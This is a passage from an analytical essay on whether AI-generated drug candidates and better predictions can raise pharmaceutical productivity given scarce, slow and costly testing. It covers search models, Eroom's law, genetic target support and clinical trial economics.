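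The model is hard to apply in practice, mainly because firms seldom know how valid their screens are. They follow up only the candidates that pass, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have done. Scannell and Bosley suggest that many people in drug discovery would dismiss a difference of 0.1 in validity as experimental noise. The model also assumes normal distributions, although other distributions often gave similar results.

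Each extra candidate is also worth more when the screen has higher validity, because the firm is more likely to pick out a good one. In the earlier example, the firm bought 1,000 candidates at $580 each, spending $580,000. If the validity of its screen doubles to 0.4 at the same price, it will buy about 1,900 and spend $1.1 million. If the price also falls by 90 per cent, it will buy about 16,600 and spend $960,000, still two-thirds more than it originally spent. Spending on candidates can therefore rise without fat tails or extra tests, provided that AI makes screens much better as well as designs cheaper.

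### When better prediction leads to more tests

So far the number of tests has been fixed. A firm that can pay for more has to decide which candidates to test, in what order, and when to stop. Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in 1979, in which a searcher faces a set of closed boxes with unknown contents. Opening a box costs money, and the searcher can keep only the best thing found. Each box has a reservation price, the sure payment that would make the searcher indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. The best strategy is to open boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and to stop once the best find so far is worth more than the reservation price of every unopened box.

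If a box costs c to open and holds a prize v with probability q and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is v − c/q. Suppose a test costs $1 million. One candidate has a 50 per cent chance of being worth $10 million, and another has a 10 per cent chance of being worth $50 million. Both are worth $5 million on average, but their reservation prices are $8 million and $40 million. The firm should test the long shot first. If it succeeds, the firm can skip the other test, whereas the long shot would still be worth testing after a success with the safer candidate.

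*Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) applies a simpler version of the rule to AI. It assumes that every success is worth the same and every test costs the same, so only the probability of success matters. A predictive model estimates that probability for each candidate. The firm ranks the candidates by probability and tests them from the top down until the next test is no longer worth its cost. A better model raises the probabilities near the top of the ranking and lowers them further down.

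The effect on the number of tests depends on how many successes the firm can use. Suppose a success is worth $10 million and a test costs $1 million. To cover its cost, a test needs at least a 10 per cent chance of producing a new success the firm can use. Suppose also that the ten leading candidates are equally promising, the rest are hopeless, and the firm has to choose all its tests in advance.

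| Chance of success for each leading candidate | Tests if every success is valuable | Tests if one success is enough | Chance of finding that one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 59% |
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 84% |

If every success is valuable, perhaps because each drug serves different patients, the firm tests every candidate with at least a 10 per cent chance of success. With better prediction, more candidates meet that threshold. If one success is enough, an extra test helps only when all the others fail. If each candidate has a 20 per cent chance, the fourth test has a 10.2 per cent chance of providing the first success, so it is just worth paying for. The fifth has only an 8.2 per cent chance, so it isn't. If each has a 60 per cent chance, two tests are so likely to produce a success that a third isn't worth its cost. Better prediction therefore first raises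 the number of tests from zero to four and then lowers it to two.

Even when every success is valuable, better prediction raises demand for tests in this model only because successes are rare and tests are fairly expensive. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a candidate picked at random is not worth testing. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates would succeed and that each success is again worth $10 million. Testing a random candidate is then worth $100,000, since it has a 1 per cent chance of success. If a test costs $1 million, a firm that cannot predict runs no tests, and a firm with perfect prediction runs ten. If a test costs $50,000, the firm that cannot predict tests all 1,000 candidates, and perfect prediction cuts that number to ten. Better prediction is therefore more likely to create demand for expensive trials and more likely to replace cheap laboratory assays.

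### Testing one at a time or all at once

A firm that needs one success can save money by waiting for each result before starting the next test. In the 2023 model of Agrawal and colleagues, such a firm ranks its candidates by predicted success, tests the top one, and continues down the list until it finds a success or reaches a candidate whose expected value is below the cost of a test. It can afford a much longer list than a firm that tests everything at once, because it pays for later tests only if the earlier ones fail.

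With ten candidates at 20 per cent each, a firm that tests in parallel runs four tests, has a 59 per cent chance of success and makes an expected profit of $1.9 million. A firm that tests them one at a time is willing to go through all ten, but runs 4.5 tests on average. It has an 89 per cent chance of success and makes an expected profit of $4.5 million.

Better prediction can shorten or lengthen a sequential search. If each candidate's chance of success rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the average number of tests falls from 4.5 to 1.7. But a better model may also identify more candidates worth trying, which increases the maximum number of tests and may increase the average. A model that mainly rules out weak candidates has the opposite effect.

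The drawback of sequential testing is that it takes longer. The table below uses the same ten candidates at 20 per cent each and assumes that each year of delay reduces the value of future profits by 10 per cent.

| Time needed for each test | Expected profit, four tests in parallel | Expected profit, up to ten in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9m | $4.5m |
| 1 year | $1.7m | $3.1m |
| 5 years | $1.1m | $1.1m |
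| 10 years | $0.7m | $0.5m |

Sequential and parallel testing are equally profitable when each test takes about five years. Cutting that time to one year adds roughly $2 million to the profit from sequential testing but only $0.6 million to the profit from parallel testing, so firms that test in sequence have more reason to invest in speed. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to run either slow tests in parallel or fast tests in sequence. A firm can get stuck with slow, parallel tests because it gains little from faster tests unless it also switches to sequential testing, which is unattractive until tests are fast.

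The paper argues that the fast arrangement may also be better for society, partly because other researchers can learn from the results. It proves that sequential testing is more profitable in its model when time costs nothing. Once the firm has to pay for speed, the paper's illustration assumes that the fast arrangement has an advantage, which could disappear if speeding up tests were very expensive. An extension to the basic model covers a further advantage of testing in sequence, which is that each result, including a failure, can improve the predictions for the remaining candidates.

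Faster tests can make a laboratory more productive even if it runs the same number each year. A laboratory that runs four year-long tests at once has to choose all four candidates with the same information. If it instead runs four three-month tests one after another, it can stop after a success or change its plans after a failure.

### Expensive tests and unreliable checks

Most development projects have intermediate checks between prediction and the final test, such as experiments in cells or animals. In *Superhuman Science*, Agrawal and colleagues work out how good a candidate has to look at the start for a firm to begin at all. Let c₁ be the cost of an intermediate check and c₂ the cost of the final test, both as fractions of the value of a success. Let x be the share of good candidates that the check wrongly rejects and y the share of bad ones that it wrongly passes. If the firm drops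 every candidate that fails the check, the minimum initial probability of success is

p* = (c₁ + y·c₂) ÷ [(1 − x)(1 − c₂) + y·c₂]

Suppose a success is worth $10 million, the check costs $100,000 and the final test costs $2 million. If the check is wrong 10 per cent of the time in each direction, the firm will start work on any candidate with at least a 4.1 per cent chance of success. If it is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to 11.3 per cent. A more accurate check stops more of the failures before the final test, so the firm can try less promising candidates. If the check is wrong 10 per cent of the time but the final test costs $4 million, the minimum is 8.6 per cent. An unreliable check can therefore reduce demand for candidates as much as an expensive final test.

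Very good predictions could make some checks unnecessary. In this example, if a candidate had more than about a 69 per cent chance of success before the more accurate check, a firm would go ahead with it even if it failed the check. The firm would therefore save $100,000 by skipping the check, if regulators allowed it. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that AI might one day replace some animal safety tests in this way, though they think that could be some distance off.

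Higher test costs can either lower or raise the value of better AI predictions. In the earlier example of a firm that can use every success and has ten leading candidates, raising their chances from 8 to 20 per cent is worth $12 million if tests cost $500,000 each, but $10 million if they cost $1 million. For a firm that needs one success and tests in parallel, raising the chances from 20 to 60 per cent is worth about $3.5 million at the lower test cost and $4.5 million at the higher one. Better prediction lets this firm run fewer tests, which saves more when each test costs more. A company looking for a single drug for a single target may therefore pay more for good predictions because trials are expensive.

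That is a reason to pay for accuracy, but not necessarily for more candidates. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, make a similar distinction in a formula for scientific productivity. They multiply a team's productivity at finding questions, finding ideas and designing candidates by the number of tests each scientist can run. They measure design productivity by the chance that a test succeeds. The number of candidates generated is not in the formula, so more designs add nothing unless they raise that chance.

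Multiplying the stages together may also understate how much slow testing limits output, because in this formula doubling the success rate doubles output however few tests a scientist can run. The chapter contrasts this with recent work by Jones, in which the slowest tasks limit total output. On Jones's figures, even infinite automation of all cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, would raise total output by only 50 per cent. The multiplied formula reasonably describes a search that ends when one candidate works, but Jones's model better describes a drug that has to pass a long trial however well chemists chose it.

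Better candidates give investors a reason to build test capacity, and Agrawal and colleagues (2023) add that more capacity makes better predictions more worth buying. They describe this as a flywheel that could speed up discovery but warn that it may not start without public support. Some evidence suggests that better predictions do lead to more test capacity. *AI in Science* reports a 2024 study by Cavalli, which found that after the arrival of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

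## Earlier surges of cheap drug candidates

The cost of proposing and screening drug candidates fell steeply several times long before generative AI. If scarce or unreliable tests limit the value of cheap candidates, those falls should have led to few additional finished drugs.

### Three technologies

Combinatorial chemistry, which drug companies adopted widely in the 1990s, made molecules cheap to produce. Chemists had traditionally made compounds one at a time. In the "split and pool" method, a chemist divides a batch of tiny beads among, say, 100 vessels, attaches a different building block in each, then mixes the beads and divides them again. After three rounds, or 300 reactions, the beads carry a million different compounds. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) estimates that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist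 could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s.

High-throughput screening made the first laboratory test cheap. Robots drop a little of each compound into plates with hundreds of small wells, add a protein involved in the disease and measure whether the compound affects it. According to the 2012 paper, the cost had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. This increased capacity only for the earliest test, and the number of patients available for trials did not change.

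Genome sequencing made it cheap to find a different kind of candidate, the target, which is a protein in the body that a drug might act on. According to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion, while a later one took a few days and about $1,000. The $3 billion includes much of the cost of learning how to sequence a genome, so the three-millionfold difference somewhat exaggerates the fall in cost.

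Companies expected more targets, more molecules and faster screening to produce more drugs. A popular strategy in the early 2000s, known as "shots on goal", was to offset a high failure rate by pushing more projects into development. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the departing leader of the firm's annual study of returns on drug research recalls that every edition since 2010 named some technology, such as genomics, as the likely answer to low productivity. Each technology took longer to produce measurable gains than optimists expected.

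### Eroom's law

The 2012 paper measured productivity as the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation. That number halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall overall. The paper named the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards in reference to Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips). *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites figures from the same research of about 40 new drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and 0.7 in the early 2000s. Scannell notes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, an essay for the OECD, that approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing.

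The 2012 paper proposed four main causes:

- The "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to improve on every good drug already on the market, as if a new song could sell only by beating the Beatles while their records were almost free.
- The "cautious regulator" problem: regulators tighten the rules after each safety failure and seldom loosen them again.
- The "throw money at it" tendency: companies add staff and projects in the hope of getting more drugs or getting them sooner, which raises costs.
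- The "basic research–brute force" bias: the industry overestimates how far molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in patients.

Only the last of these is about cheap candidates, so Eroom's law is less direct evidence that tests are scarce than it may appear. Tomašev and colleagues cite the law in arguing that physical validation will limit AI-driven science, but the decline began decades before the three technologies. If productivity halved every nine years, it had fallen about twentyfold by 1990, before combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening were in wide use.

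Scarce tests alone also can't explain a fall of this kind. In the earlier example with Hicks's formula, cheaper designs made the finished product slightly cheaper, so cheap candidates should have slightly raised the number of drugs per dollar. For that number to fall a hundredfold, either each test must have become far more expensive or each success must have required far more tests. These technologies did not visibly slow the decline before 2010. Productivity might have fallen even faster without them, but we can't check this because no comparable drug industry went without them.

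The drug industry's research spending rose from about half its net income in the early 1960s to more than its net income by the time of Scannell's essay. This rise doesn't show that cheap candidates led companies to spend more on candidates, because the spending totals combine the cost of finding molecules with the cost of trials.

### Better drugs and worse models

Scannell thinks the growing stock of cheap, good medicines is arguably the most important cause of the decline. After a patent expires, generic copies work just as well as the original and often end up costing around a tenth as much. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90 per cent now. Companies discovered and launched nearly all antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, and a new drug in either field now has to justify a much higher price than the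 old ones. Companies therefore moved towards diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread, for which it is easy to propose a treatment but hard to find one that works.

That move also made the screens worse. Scannell and Bosley argue that the best laboratory models fall out of use because they succeed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so they led to good drugs, which later became generics and left little reason to look for more. The models still in commercial use are disproportionately those that never led to a good drug. By the best-of-N formula, a large enough drop in predictive validity could have cancelled even an 800-fold gain in making molecules. The explanation is plausible but hard to check without knowing how valid past screens were.

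The new methods may also have displaced better ones. High-throughput screening usually starts from a single protein, whereas older research often gave compounds to animals and looked for a useful effect. Technology Networks describes a review of more than 30,000 studies which found that only about 9 per cent of approved small-molecule drugs came from methods based on a target. The share is low partly because the review covers 150 years, and for most of that time researchers had no means of starting from a target.

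Scannell points out that doctors in the 1950s and 1960s treated many patients as "experimental material", a practice that may have been extremely productive but would horrify people today. Some of the productivity lost since then is therefore due to protections that few people would want to remove.

### Since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell, who co-wrote the 2020 paper *Breaking Eroom's Law* with Ringel and colleagues, summarises its findings as a modest rise, small compared with the earlier fall. Approvals roughly doubled, from 20 new drugs in 2005 to 46 in 2025, according to Charles River, a contract research company. But the number of patients eligible for each new drug fell, partly because companies turned to rare diseases.

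The same paper's explanation has more to do with better screens than with more candidates. Genetic methods let researchers identify patients whose disease has a simple, known cause and build laboratory models of those diseases that predict fairly well. The methods have helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. Easier approval may also have contributed. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the number of studies supporting each approval has declined steadily since 2016, so the "cautious regulator" has lately been a weaker explanation for high costs.

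More recent figures suggest that the decline has slowed or stopped without much of a recovery. In *Talking About Eroom's Law*, the blogger tlint101 calculated a similar ratio from public data and found about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars for 2012 to 2015, followed by a slight rise up to 2024. The true ratio is probably lower, because the spending figures come from a survey of the American industry's trade association members and omit other companies whose drugs the FDA approved. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023, puts the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. It finds that productivity has stabilised but that too many drugs still fail late in development for a lasting turnaround.

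Deloitte's figures for large companies run to 2025:

| | 2010 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return on research spending | 10.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Cost per drug, discovery to launch | $1.19bn | nearly $2bn | – | $2.67bn |

The 2022 low was partly an artefact of successful COVID-19 products leaving the late-stage pipeline that Deloitte measures. The 2025 recovery depends heavily on GLP-1 therapies, the new obesity and diabetes drugs. Without them, the return would be 2.9 per cent. Costs kept rising, but more slowly than Eroom's law implied. Another fifteen years of the old trend would have multiplied the cost of a drug by about 3.2, whereas Deloitte's figure rose by a factor of 2.2.

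The number of drugs in development rose about fourfold while annual approvals roughly doubled. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026) gives counts from Citeline, which tracks drug development. The number of drugs in development, from laboratory and animal testing onwards, rose every year from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. It then fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because Citeline changed how it collects data. Some of the newer projects may still succeed, since many have been in development for only a few years.

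### Why a ligand is not yet a drug

Two public databases, ChEMBL and PubChem, contain more than a million known bioactive ligands (molecules that bind to a target), while marketed drugs number in the thousands. This comparison comes from a *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* article that Shaywitz co-authored and describes in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026).

Individual databases give counts for the stages in between. PubChem held 4.6 million compounds with at least one test result in March 2024, though many of those results were negative, according to *InertDB as a generative AI-expanded resource of biologically inactive small molecules*. ChEMBL's newer release, version 36, covers 2.8 million compounds, according to EMBL-EBI's *ChEMBL 36 is live*. In *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL*, Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) count only 17,500 compounds that are approved drugs or have entered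 clinical development. The Guide to Pharmacology (2026), a smaller database that experts compile by hand, lists 2,196 approved drugs.

| | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Compounds with a test result in PubChem | 4,600,000 |
| Known bioactive ligands | over 1,000,000 |
| Approved drugs and drugs in clinical development | 17,500 |
| Approved drugs | 2,200 |

There are thus at least 450 known ligands for every approved drug. This ratio shows that there was no shortage of molecules that bind to biological targets when AI began to produce more. It is not a failure rate, because chemists make many ligands as research tools or as slight variations on one another, with no intention of selling them all.

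A drug must do more than bind to its target. It must dissolve, survive in the body long enough to work, reach the right tissue in sufficient quantity and mostly avoid affecting other proteins. It must also be safe, and blocking its target has to help the patient. The early compounds in the rentosertib project bound strongly but failed to meet several of the other requirements. Chemists can often fix such faults by changing the molecule, but that won't help if the target has little to do with the disease.

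Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks the choice of target is the larger problem. As Shaywitz describes her argument, AI has become good at making molecules for a known mechanism, but the industry knows too little about which mechanisms matter. Companies concentrate on the few they trust. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. The pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering it each year had fallen sharply. Shaywitz adds that a good molecule aimed at the right target can still fail, for instance because too little of it reaches the tissue or the trial was badly designed.

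Financial incentives also favor testing more candidates over building better laboratory models. A company can patent a molecule, but a better model soon helps its competitors, who can copy any mechanism it reveals. Scannell reports that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, even though nearly everyone involved thought the models used to select them were inadequate. He thinks investing in this kind of "roulette" is too profitable and investing in improving the odds is not profitable enough.

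### Drugs with genetic support

Genome sequencing gave companies more drug targets and a way to choose among them. If people who inherit an unusual version of a gene are more likely to get a disease, the protein that the gene encodes is probably involved in that disease. This gives companies some evidence from humans about a target before they test a drug against it.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested how much genetic evidence helps in drug development. They matched 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, drawn from records of drug development since 2000, against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. About 7 per cent of the pairings had genetic support, meaning that the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Once in human trials, those pairings were 2.6 times as likely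 to lead to a marketed drug as the rest.

If about 10 per cent of all clinical programmes succeed, a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of roughly 23 per cent with genetic support and 9 per cent without it. A company would then need about four programmes for each approved drug instead of eleven. This is a large reduction in trials, but it is smaller than the fourfold improvement that returned spending on designs to its original level in the earlier example with Hicks's formula.

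The details fit the idea that genetic evidence improves the hypothesis. The benefit was greatest in the second and third phases of trials, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in the first, which mainly tests safety. The ratio reached 3.7 for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, where researchers can be most confident that they have the right gene. The strength of a gene's effect on the disease made no significant difference. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* found that targets with a probably harmful change in the protein-coding part of the gene were 2.84 times as likely to reach approval, compared with 1.57 times for targets backed by a weaker, statistical kind of evidence. Both studies rely on Citeline's records, so they are not fully independent.

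Type 2 diabetes gives an idea of what happens when researchers simply have more genetic hypotheses. Surveys comparing the DNA of many people raised the number of genes associated with the disease from 217 to 862. Minikel and colleagues then counted how many of the earlier genes, and how many of the newer ones, were already targeted by marketed diabetes drugs.

| Type of genetic evidence | Genes | Targets of marketed drugs | Share |
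|---|---|---|---|
| Single-gene forms of diabetes | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Earlier surveys only | 217 | 1 | 0.46% |
| New in later surveys | 645 | 2 | 0.31% |

The counts are very small, and the newest findings are too recent for anyone to have developed and launched a drug in response. Even so, genes from surveys were far weaker leads than genes known to cause diabetes by themselves, and the surveys produced many more of them.

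The main weakness of this research is that in most cases researchers found the genetic link after the drug programme had begun, so companies had not chosen the target because of it. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the gain from choosing targets on genetic evidence remains unclear. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, partly addressed this by checking whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. It did for single-gene diseases, but they could not claim the same for genetic evidence in general.

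Companies have been slow to use the evidence. Only 4.8 per cent of the pairings in active trials had genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2 per cent among those that companies had abandoned or completed. Among targets that had reached human trials and had at least one genetically supported use, unsupported uses outnumbered supported ones 17 to 1. One reason is that some supported targets are hard to exploit, for example because a drug would have to increase a protein's activity instead of blocking it. Another is that development takes a long time. Programmes that started from a genetic finding took 13 years on average to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval. Most of the links that Minikel and colleagues counted are only a few years old, so at that pace the drugs based on them would arrive around 2040.

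## What makes clinical trials slow and costly

These genetically based drugs took roughly eight years to go from first trial to approval, close to the median of 8.3 years that OpenAI gives for clinical development of innovative drugs. Most of the design work is done before this period begins. A better molecule's value to a company depends partly on what takes up those eight years and whether the molecule can shorten them.

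### The three phases

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before a company asks for approval. FDA's public guide to clinical research, *Step 3*, gives the usual size and length of each phase and a rough pass rate. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer pass rates, from Citeline's records for 2014 to 2023.

| Phase | Main purpose | Participants | Length | Pass rate, FDA | Pass rate, Norstella |
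|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | 70% | 47% |
| II | Early signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% | 28% |
| III | Proof of benefit, rarer side effects | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% | 55% |

Regulators approve 92 per cent of the drugs that companies submit. Multiplied together, Norstella's rates imply that 6.7 per cent of the drugs that enter trials are approved, or one in 15. The FDA's rates give about the same total, but with many more of the failures in Phase III. Other analysts use a benchmark of 10 per cent. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises that benchmark for relying on short periods and a biased method of linking one phase to the next.

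The Phase I pass rate has dropped from over 75 per cent in 2006–08 to below 40 per cent. Norstella attributes part of the drop to biological measurements that show early on whether a drug is having its intended effect, so companies can stop before paying for a larger trial. More failures in Phase I can therefore save money, although pass rates in the later phases have fallen too.

Estimates of cost vary widely. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a cost of $670.8 million, including failures and capital, and a duration of 10.8 years for the three trial phases of an average cancer drug. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million for developing any new drug, with a range of $318 million to $2.8 billion. It also notes that Phase III trials for rare diseases cost about a quarter as much as other Phase III trials. According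 to McKinsey, the late-stage trials that support approval often cost more than $40,000 per patient. At $40,000 per patient, a trial with 3,000 patients costs $120 million.

### Where the time goes

Before the first dose, the company has to prepare an application to the regulator, and each hospital needs an ethics committee's approval, a signed contract and trained staff. The company then recruits patients, treats and follows them, and analyses the results. The table gives illustrative times, in months, for a trial of 1,000 patients who each take a drug for a year. In the original plan, 100 hospitals each enrol one patient every two months.

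| | Original plan | Twice as many hospitals | Paperwork and analysis twice as fast | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Recruitment | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Treatment of the last patient to join | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 32 | 37 | 27 |

Money can speed up recruitment, and AI can speed up writing and analysis, but neither shortens the year of treatment. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted in Primack and Rychlewski's *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026), expects AI to help mainly with statistics and documents. He doubts that it will do the harder work of opening hundreds of sites, negotiating with them, enrolling patients and checking data. Extra hospitals may also be hard to find. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that more than half of trial sites are short of capacity.

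Regulators spend little of the eight years reading applications. The FDA has 30 days to review a request to start human trials. In *Proxy Praxis*, a study of how trials measure success, the think tank Institute for Progress puts the usual wait for a final decision at about six months, though the FDA's target for an ordinary application is ten months. The evidence regulators require adds far more time. According to Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*, more than a year passes on average between a company's first formal meeting with the FDA about a drug and its application to begin trials.

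Trials have been getting longer. In OpenAI's figures, the average length rose 8 per cent, from 83.1 months for 2008 to 2013 to 89.8 months for 2014 to 2018. Bain reports an increase of more than a third over the past decade. The two cover different periods and probably measure different things, but neither is evidence that faster drug discovery has sped up trials.

### Waiting for events

Many Phase III trials depend on counting events, such as heart attacks, fractures or deaths. The trial has to continue until there are enough events to show whether they are less common among people taking the drug. If half the participants take the drug and half do not, the number needed is roughly

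events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln h)² ≈ 31.4 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the risk of an event with the drug divided by the risk without it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the trial's power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80 per cent.

For a drug that cuts risk by 30 per cent, h is 0.7 and the trial needs about 247 events. If on average 1 per cent of participants have an event each year, 100 people followed for three years produce three events, so the trial needs about 8,200 people. That average means a yearly risk of 1.18 per cent without the drug and 0.82 per cent with it. In the table, the risk without the drug stays at 1.18 per cent and the drug's effectiveness varies.

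| Cut in risk | Events needed | Participants needed over three years | Time needed with 8,200 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 19,900 | 7.2 years |
| 30% | 247 | 8,200 | 3 years |
| 50% | 65 | 2,500 | 11 months |
| 70% | 22 | 900 | 4 months |

These figures leave out recruitment and dropouts, and the formula is rough when events are few. Even so, a trial of a drug that halves risk needs about a quarter as many events as a trial of one that cuts risk by 30 per cent, so the developer can run a much smaller trial or finish a large one much sooner.

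Even a trial of a perfect drug needs at least about six events, all in the comparison group, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 2,500 participants and a yearly risk of 1.18 per cent, six events take about five months to occur. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, as it might be for a disease that develops over decades, they take nearly five years.

Existing drugs make the wait longer, a problem known as "better than the Beatles". When a good treatment is available, the comparison group usually has to receive it, so fewer people in that group have events. If an older drug already halves the risk in the example, a trial of a new drug that cuts the remaining risk by 30 per cent needs about 16,500 participants.

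A smaller trial also reveals less about safety. If nobody in a group of n people has a particular side effect, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3 in n. A trial of 8,200 people gives the drug to 4,100 of them, so it can rule out a side effect that affects more than about one person in 1,400. With 2,500 participants, the limit is about one in 400. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib shows why detecting harms matters. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found a higher risk of stroke. According to the Institute for Progress, the company spent 12 years and an estimated $1.6 billion on the programme, which enrolled more than 16,000 women.

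### Could trials take a year?

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether the benefit is worth the harm. A drug with a large effect can be tested on fewer patients and can qualify for faster approval. The forecast of one-year trials assumes that powerful AI would produce many such drugs. Better animal and cell models could also reduce the number of attempts each treatment needs.

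Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Being confident in a drug does not make patients enrol faster, hospitals sign contracts sooner or side effects appear earlier. Even a drug that is almost certain to work must show a benefit, and in chronic diseases the outcomes that matter most may take years to appear. For a drug against ageing, a trial that measured deaths could take decades.

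Teslo also doubts that AI can become so accurate without faster trials. Current models are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Small early trials show researchers how a drug behaves in people and how the disease responds. AI needs that information to design better drugs, so slow trials also slow improvements in its designs.

Teslo was responding to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and attributes the one-year forecast in it to Amodei. According to the transcript, Amodei said that trials would go much faster but "not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposed that they would take a year. The mistake matters little, because Amodei's essay gives the same figure.

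Separating the chance that a drug works from how well it works makes the disagreement easier to settle. If AI raises the chance of success from 10 to 90 per cent but the successful drugs are no more effective than today's, each trial still needs as many patients and as much time, though the company saves money by running fewer failed trials. If AI instead produces drugs that cut a risk by 50 per cent when earlier ones cut it by 30 per cent, trials can be smaller. Teslo is right about the first case and Amodei about the second, at least for diseases in which events are common enough.

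Amodei's argument is weakest for diseases that progress slowly and for drugs whose safety takes years to establish. In the interview with Patel, Amodei worries that AI will discover drugs faster than the approval system can handle them, and calls for reform. Amodei and Teslo both want trials to change, but Teslo does not expect better molecules to change them.

### What the Covid-19 vaccines showed

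The Covid-19 vaccines are Amodei's main example of a fast trial. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Moderna chose the genetic sequence for its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, so almost all of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing.

Pfizer and BioNTech's main Covid-19 vaccine trial enrolled about 43,000 people. Of the 170 cases it counted, 162 were among people who had received a placebo. The difference was so large that far fewer cases would have been convincing. The virus was also spreading quickly, and people fell ill within days of infection. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as long to record as many cases with the same number of volunteers.

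Governments ordered doses before the trials had finished, so companies could overlap stages they normally run one after another and start manufacturing vaccines before knowing whether they worked. Volunteers were also plentiful because nearly everyone was at risk.

Money and urgency can therefore remove much of the delay in setting up and recruiting for a trial, but they cannot make fractures or dementia appear sooner. A government could place similar advance orders for another disease, but infections are that frequent only during an epidemic.

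### A disease with good models and few drugs

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's main evidence that good predictions do not guarantee investment. Removing a rat's ovaries causes bone loss much like that of women after menopause. These rats' responses predict human responses so well that 83.7 per cent of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. The disease affects more than 10 million Americans, yet Teslo counts only two candidate treatments in late-stage development.

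The trials are the main obstacle. Even people at high risk seldom break a bone in any one year, and falls and age affect the risk as well as bone strength. Phase III trials that count fractures typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, last three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Suppose such a trial costs $500 million. The company's average Phase III bill for each success is then

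| | Success rate | Cost of one trial | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average screen | 57.8% | $500m | $865m |
| Osteoporosis | 83.7% | $500m | $597m |
| Perfect screen | 100% | $500m | $500m |
| Osteoporosis with a cheaper trial | 83.7% | $100m | $119m |

Even a perfect screen of candidate treatments cannot reduce the cost of a success below the cost of one trial. When most trials already succeed, making trials cheaper saves far more than improving predictions. Better predictions could save much more for a disease in which only one trial in ten succeeds.

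The small number of osteoporosis drugs in development probably has other causes too. Good older drugs exist, and the Institute for Progress reports that fewer than 15 per cent of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment. Romosozumab, the most recent drug, reached few patients because of its price, the need for injections and warnings about heart risks. A company might therefore hesitate to develop another drug even if trials were cheap. But the head of Entera Bio, which is developing one of the two candidates, told the institute that a fracture trial would be far too expensive for a company of its size.

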